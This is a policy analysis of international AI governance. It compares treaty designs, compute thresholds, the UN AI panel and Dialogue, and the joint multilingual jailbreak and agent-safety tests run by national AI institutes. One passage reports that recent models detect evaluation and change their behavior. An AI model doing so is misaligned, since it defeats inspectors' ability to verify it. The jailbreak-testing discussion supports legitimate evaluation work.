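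Under Miotti's dispute clause, states that disagree about the treaty's meaning consult each other and seek a settlement by negotiation "or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". They could take the dispute to a court only if they all agreed. A party can also leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Because each party judges this for itself, a state that expected an unwelcome interpretation could leave before anyone enforced it.

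The MIRI agreement would be harsher on states that stay outside it. Non-members may not own or operate chips without supervision if those chips could lead to superintelligence, and they face the same Protective Actions as members. Members promise not to treat those actions as aggression, but non-members have made no such promise, and under article 34 of the Vienna Convention the members cannot make it for them. Scher and colleagues suggest a gentler arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, and it could accept AI inspections the same way.

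The table compares the four designs other than Trager's.

| Design | Who defines key terms | Who changes thresholds | Who finds a breach | Who settles disputes | Appeal or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman | States set red lines; the agency adds standards | States, in periodic reviews | The agency, on its member states' authority | No clause | No clause |
| Belfield | National institutes and summits, later the agency | Governments, at summits | The agency monitors; chip exporters act on the result | Not drafted | Members can reassess a country that complies |
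| Miotti | The treaty | A yearly conference reviews them; a future agency adjusts them | States report suspicions to the UN Security Council; a future agency verifies | The disputing states, by any peaceful means they agree on | No appeal; exit on six months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty, with a division to interpret the research limits | The Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council | The Executive Council | The Executive Council | No court in the dispute article; outsiders lose access to AI chips |

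### What inspectors can measure

The main objection to the nuclear model is that AI is harder to measure. An inspector can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but a trained AI model is a computer file. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, lists other differences that critics raise: AI has uses across the whole economy, private actors do much of the research, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes fast. Measurement matters most for interpreting rules, because governments that cannot measure a breach will argue about the wording instead.

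Tests of what a model can do are still immature, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Rewording a question slightly can change a model's score significantly, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Righetti argues in the same review that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be little help to a beginner who wants to make a weapon.

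Inspecting AI models also differs from inspecting uranium because recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Rost adds that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training logs does not solve the problem. A model's values are harder to measure than its abilities. Inspectors would have to infer those values from the model's behavior, which may change once the model is in use.

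Belfield replies that an agency could inspect the hardware used to produce the model. The most expensive training runs need enormous data centers, and by 2030 one run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. An agency could assign every advanced chip an identity number and keep a register of owners. It could send coded challenges to chips at random and time their responses, since a chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer to respond. Inspectors would visit occasionally to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

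The MIRI draft would require every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, a secret training run would need two years of continuous work to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and realistically about four. The lower limit of 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, would be harder to enforce, because the same cluster could pass it within a week or two and the agency would have to trust the owner to report it.

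Scher and colleagues also think numerical limits avoid disputes. They write that such caps are common, "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language", and give the example of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. This is largely right, but even a numerical limit leaves something to interpret. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft uses a 16-bit standard or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or its later refinement too.

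The right compute limit would also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, so an agency would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same level of ability. Governments would probably argue over each change. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare already differ by a factor of ten thousand on where regulation should start, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

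Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that nuclear history can be useful to AI researchers even where the two technologies differ, because they can learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One such lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international organization. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Belfield's proposal could meet the same complaint, since the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. Belfield answers that American export controls already deny China advanced chips and that the new agreement would at least offer a way to regain access to them. That is a fair point about trade, but China would be accepting safeguards that its rivals had written and would continue to interpret.

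Monitoring chips and data centers is a good answer to the objection for training, but not for how a finished model treats its users. One remote check that Belfield describes shows an auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Companies and governments might accept the check for that reason, but it could never detect a chatbot that leaves the opposition's newspapers out of its answers.

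### The test dispute under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is the strongest of the five designs because it contains both an express power to interpret and a council that can impose penalties. As written, however, it would not cover the test dispute. A company can confine a chatbot to an official list of sources by changing its standing instructions or filtering its web searches. Neither involves training, and the draft explicitly excludes prompting from the methods it controls.

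Even a company that retrained its model to favor the listed sources would use very little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per model weight for each word fragment in the training text. Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million fragments would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the monitoring threshold.

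If the members added the ban on covert political manipulation to the agreement, the draft would help with one of the open points, whose conduct counts. Its existing duties cover both what a government does and what it permits others to do in its territory. If the new article took the same form, a state that ordered chatbot companies to carry out such manipulation could not shift the blame to them. Chesterman notes a similar rule in the general law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for people who act under its direction or control.

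The complaining state would send its notice, and the ordering state would reply within five days that a published order is not covert. The Executive Council could then approve an inspection by consensus, and the ordering state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The inspectors could record which outlets the chatbots leave out, but somebody would still have to decide whether those omissions are manipulation.

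The Research Controls division would have no power to rule on manipulation, because its authority covers research that makes AI more capable or endangers verification. The Director-General's emergency powers cover computing thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. An international body has only the powers that states give it, so neither set of powers would cover a new article on manipulation unless the members extended it.

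The members could say so, but governments would have much more to lose. If the Director-General halves a computing limit, every government knows what to do and can check whether its rivals have done it. A ruling that "manipulate" includes leaving out information would apply to search filters, school chatbots and news assistants in every member state, and many governments would see it as a threat to their own election laws. The thirty-day emergency power would be especially awkward, because a temporary definition of manipulation could take effect three weeks before an election and expire a week after it.

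Testing the chatbots would not settle the question either. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some proposals would have evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, including "persuasion & manipulation". Such a test estimates how well a model can change people's opinions. A chatbot that argued openly and very well might score high without breaking the treaty. The complaining state might also be objecting to a chatbot that scores low because it blandly repeats the official sources.

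The remaining option is the Executive Council, which could adjudicate the complaint but has no definition to apply. If a finding needs consensus, either the United States or China could block it to protect itself or a friendly state. The penalties also fit poorly, since confiscating chips would not settle which newspapers the ordering state should add. That state would probably keep its list until the United States and China both had a reason to object to it.

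## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The United Nations already has two AI bodies, both much weaker than the agencies that Belfield and MIRI propose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes reports. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and campaigners. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create both as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The General Assembly worked out the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

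### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in one annual report and any shorter thematic briefs they think necessary. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's motto.

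The panel is limited to "existing research", so it can assess only what others have already found, whereas IAEA inspectors take their own samples. If no researcher has examined a country's chatbots, the panel can say little about them. It also has no right to enter a company's premises or demand data.

The Dialogue is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. It meets for up to two days a year, alongside another UN conference. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterward. The resolution has no voting rule for the Dialogue, presumably because participants make no decisions that would need a vote.

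A clause in the preamble limits both bodies to non-military matters. The panel has already had to interpret this clause, and decided that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate so far as it concerns the military domain. Any organization has to make small interpretations of its own mandate, and the Assembly could overrule this one at any time.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy" and that the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body either. The "authoritative assessments" promised on the same page would have only scientific authority.

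The Assembly could rewrite the resolution, but that would not make the panel's interpretations binding on governments. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can bind members on internal matters such as the budget, but otherwise it mostly makes recommendations. It cannot give the panel a power over states that the Assembly itself lacks. Governments would need a treaty to make the interpretations binding.

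### The vote on the panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats. The Secretary-General recommended a list, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on it. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

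The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", but few governments agreed. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest. Despite the American objection, the panel has two American members, the most the resolution allows for any nationality. China and Germany also have two each.

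The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. Its funding is a weaker point. The resolution calls for the UN to support the panel within existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, including from the private sector. AI companies could therefore help pay for it, although donors' contributions must be public.

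These arrangements suit a scientific body better than an interpreter of law. The United Nations describes the members' backgrounds as technical AI, applied AI and safety, and AI policy and ethics, with no mention of treaty law. The panel's first report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. That is sensible for a review of research, but a legal ruling on the test dispute would have to be clearer, because the ordering state would want to know exactly which sentence obliged it to change its list.

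### What the panel reported

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The preliminary report warns that governments face an "evidence dilemma" in which they need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure whether they work.

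The findings on political persuasion are the most relevant to the test dispute. Developers can make a language model up to 51% more persuasive with further training after the initial stage, and their instructions can add another 27%. In one laboratory experiment, a model tuned for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Raters judged 15% to 40% of such models' claims to be probable misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. In a study across 37 countries, language models rated countries with tighter media control more favorably. The panel suggests that state media might be shaping the models through their training data.

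The panel writes that AI interference in elections implicates the rights to privacy, freedom of thought, access to information and participation in public affairs, and cites articles 17, 18, 19 and 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It does not explain what those articles forbid or accuse any state of breaking them.

Elsewhere the panel is less careful about being non-prescriptive. It calls for a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that persuade people, and describes this as the "most urgent governance shift required". It also says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. These look like policy recommendations. A government that disliked them could complain that the panel had exceeded its mandate, but nobody is specifically assigned to rule on such a complaint. The Assembly, which hears from the panel's co-chairs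 up to twice a year, could tell them that the panel had overstepped, or narrow the mandate later.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance figures vary widely. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. At an event described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs had spoken of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Two other large UN meetings took place in Geneva that week, which may explain some of the difference. The United Nations'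 *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also gives 163 countries, so that is probably the safest country count.

The United States was absent. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls this an important political signal, because American policy shapes the positions of many smaller countries as well as the AI industry.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw. The first is that AI could do a lot of good if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit. The third is that developers and governments must consider human rights, particularly the protection of children, at every stage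 of a system's life. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these statements, which leave most of the difficult questions open. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs, who admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments would have to settle all three before they could create a body to interpret AI rules.

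Even on human rights, governments agree less than they appear to. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compares the speeches. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the Turkish and Japanese statements did not mention human rights either. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law, although Uruguay also delivered the Group of 77 statement. Silence in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, and Japan has long been a party to the Covenant. But *Dialogue as Governance* concludes that a worldwide approach to AI based on human rights divides governments, and it predicts more progress on access to the technology.

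The summary has little legal weight. Governments did not negotiate it, which also reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. It is two ambassadors' account of a conference, not an agreement between a treaty's parties about what the treaty means, and there is no worldwide AI treaty to interpret.

Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move on to obligations, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They argue that researchers have already documented many of the harms and that more conversation will not add much. They may well be right, but as they point out, the Dialogue lacks the legal authority to do what they ask.

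### How climate advice entered binding law

Climate change offers an encouraging precedent for the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, cites climate change and biodiversity as areas where scientific advice has spurred collective action. He thinks such advice only works when the advisers balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

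Two UN bodies set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research, and it still only gives advice. But its findings now affect states' legal obligations because governments and judges have used them several times.

The IPCC's work gains legal force most directly through the text of the Paris Agreement of 2015. Article 13 requires each country to report its emissions using methods that the IPCC has accepted and the parties have agreed on, which makes an advisory body's technical manual part of a treaty duty. Article 4 also refers to emission cuts "in accordance with best available science", without naming the IPCC.

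The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. When governments adopted it, they invited the IPCC to study the lower figure. The IPCC reported in 2018 that warming of 1.5°C would do considerably less damage than 2°C, and that staying near 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties included the 45% figure in a formal decision and resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit.

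In March 2023 the General Assembly, on Vanuatu's initiative, asked the ICJ what duties states have regarding climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. They took the science mainly from the IPCC's reports, which the participants accepted as the best available. They treated later decisions by the Paris Agreement's parties as an agreement about the treaty's meaning, under article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, and held that limiting warming to 1.5°C had become its primary temperature goal. A state therefore has only limited freedom over the content of its climate plan, which must be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal.

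The judges also found that customary law requires every state to take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the care required depends partly on what scientists know about the danger. An IPCC report can therefore raise the standard even for a state that never joined the Paris Agreement or has left it.

In this process, the parties interpreted the treaty in their decisions and the ICJ later interpreted it too, but the IPCC never did. The ICJ's opinion is not binding either, but the duties it describes are, and other judges take such opinions seriously. For example, in 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius. Two years later, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on that opinion in a binding judgment and rejected the argument that Britain still had a claim to the islands.

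Government delegates also approve the summary for policymakers in the IPCC's reports line by line. This process is slow and sometimes softens the wording, but makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science in court later. The AI panel can publish without anyone's approval, which makes it faster and more independent, but a government that dislikes a finding can truthfully say it never accepted it.

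### What the AI panel could do without an AI treaty

The AI panel has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement. No worldwide treaty requires states to regulate AI according to the best available science, and no Conference of the Parties can adopt the panel's findings as a shared goal. The panel also has no measure as convenient as temperature for a treaty to limit. Even if everybody accepted its figures on persuasion, it is not obvious which of them a treaty should limit.

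But existing treaties also apply to AI, even though most do not mention it. More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information of all kinds. Under article 19, a state may restrict that right only by law and where necessary for certain purposes, such as public order or the rights of others. Whether a restriction is necessary depends partly on facts. A court deciding whether election falsehoods justified a limit on chatbots would want to know how much damage the falsehoods do and whether a milder measure would work. The panel's reports would be an obvious source, and a judge could cite them without the panel needing a new mandate.

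The Human Rights Committee, the Covenant's expert body, said in its 1996 comment on article 25 that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". The comment is only a recommended interpretation, and it does not settle whether leaving out sources is manipulation. Research on how omissions affect voters could help the committee answer that question.

Customary law offers a second route, though a less promising one for this dispute. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Once the panel has publicly described a danger, a government can less easily claim that it did not know. This could matter for cross-border cyberattacks that use AI, but it would not help much against a government that restricts the chatbots its own voters use. No international court has yet found a general duty of care for AI like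 the one for the climate.

So the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could influence how judges apply existing rules, but its reports cannot create new constraints on AI. Even this influence may take a long time. The ICJ's climate opinion came 37 years after the IPCC began its work, and climate science changes more slowly than AI. The AI panel admits that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field requires a commitment to revision. A court that spent two years on a case might rely on tests of models no longer in use.

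### The "common understandings" of 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Unlike the first pair, they must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

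The consultations are the closest thing in the resolution to a negotiated outcome, and their drafting history shows how cautious governments were. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, a June 2025 draft envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced this with intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration. By August the declaration had also been dropped, leaving only the consultations.

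In principle, common understandings could still affect the meaning of a binding rule, because a later agreement about a treaty needs no particular form. If all UN members agreed by consensus that the Covenant's right to information covers answers from chatbots, nearly every party to the Covenant would have joined that agreement, and a judge would have good reason to take it into account.

But the wording of the mandate makes this unlikely. "Priority areas" are subjects for future work, and agreeing that elections are a priority does not interpret anything. Anyone who read more into the text would have to explain why governments removed first the resolution and then the declaration. A judge might well be as cautious here as the Hong Kong court was about the British and Chinese officials' "common view".

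The co-chairs could still aim for something more specific. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes several possible outcomes, including a declaration on AI and information integrity. Such a declaration might help with the test dispute if it said that chatbots should tell users about official limits on their sources. If it only promised to protect the integrity of information, both states could sign it and still disagree, since the ordering state says its list serves that purpose.

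### The review of the Global Digital Compact

The September 2027 review could change the two bodies. Under the last paragraph of resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The panel would probably continue, since its members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but a government that wanted to end it could dispute this. Because the Assembly wrote the resolution and can change it, the Assembly would have final authority to interpret it under the reasoning of the Jaworzina opinion.

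The scope governments set for the Global Digital Compact review will determine whether it covers more than the Compact itself. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that a narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's paragraphs. A wide one could compare all international AI arrangements, including those that poorer countries have no part in. Officials appointed by the President of the General Assembly will run the process, and Schoemaker warns that the scope may already be fixed when a new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027.

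The Assembly could usefully widen the panel's mandate without giving it legal authority. For instance, it could let the panel commission its own tests of chatbots, or let governments refer factual questions to it. The panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". But testing a particular country's chatbots would bring the panel much closer to accusing governments, and some of the 117 governments that voted for its members might regret doing so.

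Schoemaker also proposes peer review, in which governments examine one another's policies, and argues that this has changed states' behavior before without binding authority. One example is the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members regularly question each other about human rights. In a similar review for AI, the ordering state would have to explain its source list in public, and other governments could recommend that it add a notice for users, though it could reject the recommendation. Having to give reasons might persuade a government that cares about its reputation to add a notice, but a government determined to hide the opposition's newspapers would probably attend the review and change nothing.

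The review could also shrink the mandate. The United States opposes both bodies, and while it has no veto in the Assembly, UN members usually try to agree on texts like this by consensus. They might accept a smaller mandate to get the United States to support the text, or even just not to object.

### Asking the International Court of Justice

The General Assembly can already get a serious legal interpretation by asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which article 96 of the UN Charter allows it to do on any legal question. Unlike the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency, it does not need another body's permission to ask. It also does not need a large majority. In 2008 it voted 77 to 6 to ask about Kosovo's declaration of independence, and the 74 abstentions did not count.

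The panel and the Dialogue cannot ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. The Assembly may authorize other UN organs to request one, but only on legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. The ICJ applied this limit in 1996, when it refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons was lawful because the question lay outside that organization's work. It answered a similar question from the Assembly on the same day. The panel's job is to summarize research, so it would have trouble showing that a question about a treaty's meaning fell within the scope of its activities.

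The panel's reports could still reach the ICJ's judges. The court's Statute requires a request for an advisory opinion to come with all documents likely to throw light on the question, and in a case about AI those would surely include the panel's assessments. The panel's evidence would then support a legal interpretation by a body competent to give one, much as the IPCC's did in the climate case.

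The state whose conduct is at issue might object that the request bypassed its consent, since states normally have to agree before the ICJ can decide a dispute between them. Britain made this objection in the Chagos case, but the judges answered the request because decolonization was a long-standing concern of the whole UN. The objection would be stronger against a question about one country's chatbots than against a general question about what states owe to voters who use AI.

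### The test dispute at the United Nations

The complaining state could not file a complaint with the panel, which has no procedure for one. The panel could choose to write a thematic brief on chatbots and elections, but the brief would be limited to existing research. It would describe the problem in general terms unless a university had already tested the ordering state's chatbots.

Both sides could quote the preliminary report. The panel describes a new "manipulation architecture" that adapts to each user and creates a false impression of popular support. The ordering state would point out that its list does neither, since every user gets the same sources. The complaining state would cite another passage, which includes system design, and the algorithms that decide what content reaches which users, among the choices that shape persuasion. An official source list is such a choice. The panel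 has not said which description fits a treaty's ban on covert manipulation, and under its mandate it probably should not.

The panel could help with the method of testing. It advises evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not only the model. If the order works entirely through the chatbot's instructions or its web search, a test of the model alone would miss the list.

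At the Dialogue, the complaining state could raise the matter in a speech, but there would be little time to discuss it. If each of the 163 delegations at Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have lasted more than eight hours. The ordering state would reply that it was protecting voters from disinformation, and the co-chairs might record that delegations had expressed different views on the integrity of information.

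The governments that wrote the invented treaty could give the panel a larger role by requiring chatbots to disclose their sources using a method that the panel had accepted and the parties had agreed on. The Paris Agreement has a similar rule for counting emissions with methods accepted by the IPCC. The Assembly would have to give the panel this new task, because the panel now reviews research and does not approve methods. Inspectors could then check whether the ordering state's chatbots carried a proper notice, but not whether a chatbot with such a notice was manipulating people by what it left out.

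An advisory opinion is the UN's best route for answering that question. The Assembly could ask whether a ban on covert manipulation covers official limits on sources that users cannot see. The ordering state could vote against the request but not block it, and the judges would use the Vienna Convention's rules to interpret the word "covertly". Their answer would be useful to every member with a similar list, but the ordering state would not have to obey it. The climate opinion also took almost 28 months from the Assembly's request, long enough for the ordering state to hold an election with its list still in force.

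## The network of national AI institutes

Several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI models. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission met in San Francisco and formed an international network. These institutes run tests themselves, while the UN panel only reviews other people's research. To grade a chatbot's answers, they have to decide which ones are acceptable, and that can come very close to interpreting a rule.

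### A forum without a treaty

The network's founding text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). In it, the institutes' leaders describe the network as a forum and plan to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. They commit to very little, since all four plans are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement is not a treaty and has no voting rule or dispute clause. The network has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or go to court in its own name.

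The planned guidance includes shared approaches to "interpreting tests of advanced systems". This means agreeing on what a test result shows about a model, which is different from deciding what a law requires of the model's developer.

Most members of the network cannot impose binding requirements even in their own countries. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, points out that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, cannot punish a company or make it delay a model. The European Commission's AI Office does enforce parts of the EU AI Act, but that power comes from EU law, and membership in the network does not add to it.

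In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety" from the name. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

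Two of the leading governments had already changed their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rost notes that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, which was easy because ministers had created it without legislation. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in June 2025 the commerce secretary told it to help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, whose notice *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the center takes part in the network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

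### The joint tests

The United States, Britain and Singapore led a first trial just before the San Francisco meeting. They wanted a "proof-of-concept" for international testing, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The trial tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on standard sets of questions on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, according to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute. It showed that testing in several languages was feasible, but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

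Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The ten languages ranged from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts were requests for help with violent or nonviolent crime, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking).

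Human annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English and were weakest against jailbreaking. A third model also graded the answers, and its grades differed from the humans' in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% of cases in Japanese.

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two further models graded the results and disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and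 the grader. These are rough figures from single runs, and the institutes were more interested in the methods than the scores. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests for that strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise. Rost writes that it withdrew from joint testing and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That now seems too strong, because CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and the network's first full guidance document relies heavily on an American draft.

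### When a test decides what a norm means

Singapore's institute wrote the annotation guide for the second exercise, and the others helped refine its definitions as they went. An acceptable answer could state facts but could not promote, enable, endorse or encourage harm. These words are about as open to dispute as "covertly" is in the invented treaty.

One prompt asked how a rogue agent in a "digital war" had learned to disable copyright protection. The model gave similar answers in English and French. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. Both applied the same rule but disagreed about how much detail counts as "enabling".

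National law caused a different problem. A Canadian annotator graded Cantonese answers on the assumption that the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts were meant to test whether the models would help violate copyright, including one about T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. But the poem's Canadian copyright expired on 1 January 2016, so copying it there no longer infringes copyright. In Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A worldwide ban on helping users infringe copyright would therefore require different answers in the two countries. This kind of local customization is fairly harmless, but somebody still had to choose which country's law the test would apply.

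The guide's treatment of warnings matters more for the test dispute. One model explained how to make AI-generated videos of a public figure to spread fake news, but warned against doing so. This counted as acceptable under the guide, although the Canadian annotator called the definition questionable. Another answer gave no harmful instructions but failed because it lacked a warning about the ethics of tracing other people's digital art. In the same exercise, an annotator rejected advice on DNA-testing a named man's hair despite its warnings. The institutes had not really settled whether a warning makes a harmful answer acceptable.

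Seah and colleagues raise similar questions about agents. They ask whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. An agent that sends the data passes if the transfer counts as harmless and fails if it counts as a leak. In the website case, many governments would want to know who had blocked the site and why.

None of these decisions had legal effect. But if a regulator accepted such a test as proof of compliance, developers would train their models to satisfy the annotation guide. The guide's treatment of warnings would then determine what the rule meant in practice, at least until a court ruled otherwise.

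### The guidance of 2026

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. Members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should specify what they are testing before they begin and consider different languages and cultures. They left open whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm.

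The first full document followed in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It recommends that they define precisely what they are measuring, check a sample of the software's grades against human judgments, and keep the questions used to refine a test separate from those that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% of the questions go to refinement. Much of this builds on draft guidance that the American agency hopes will see "voluntary adoption" (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

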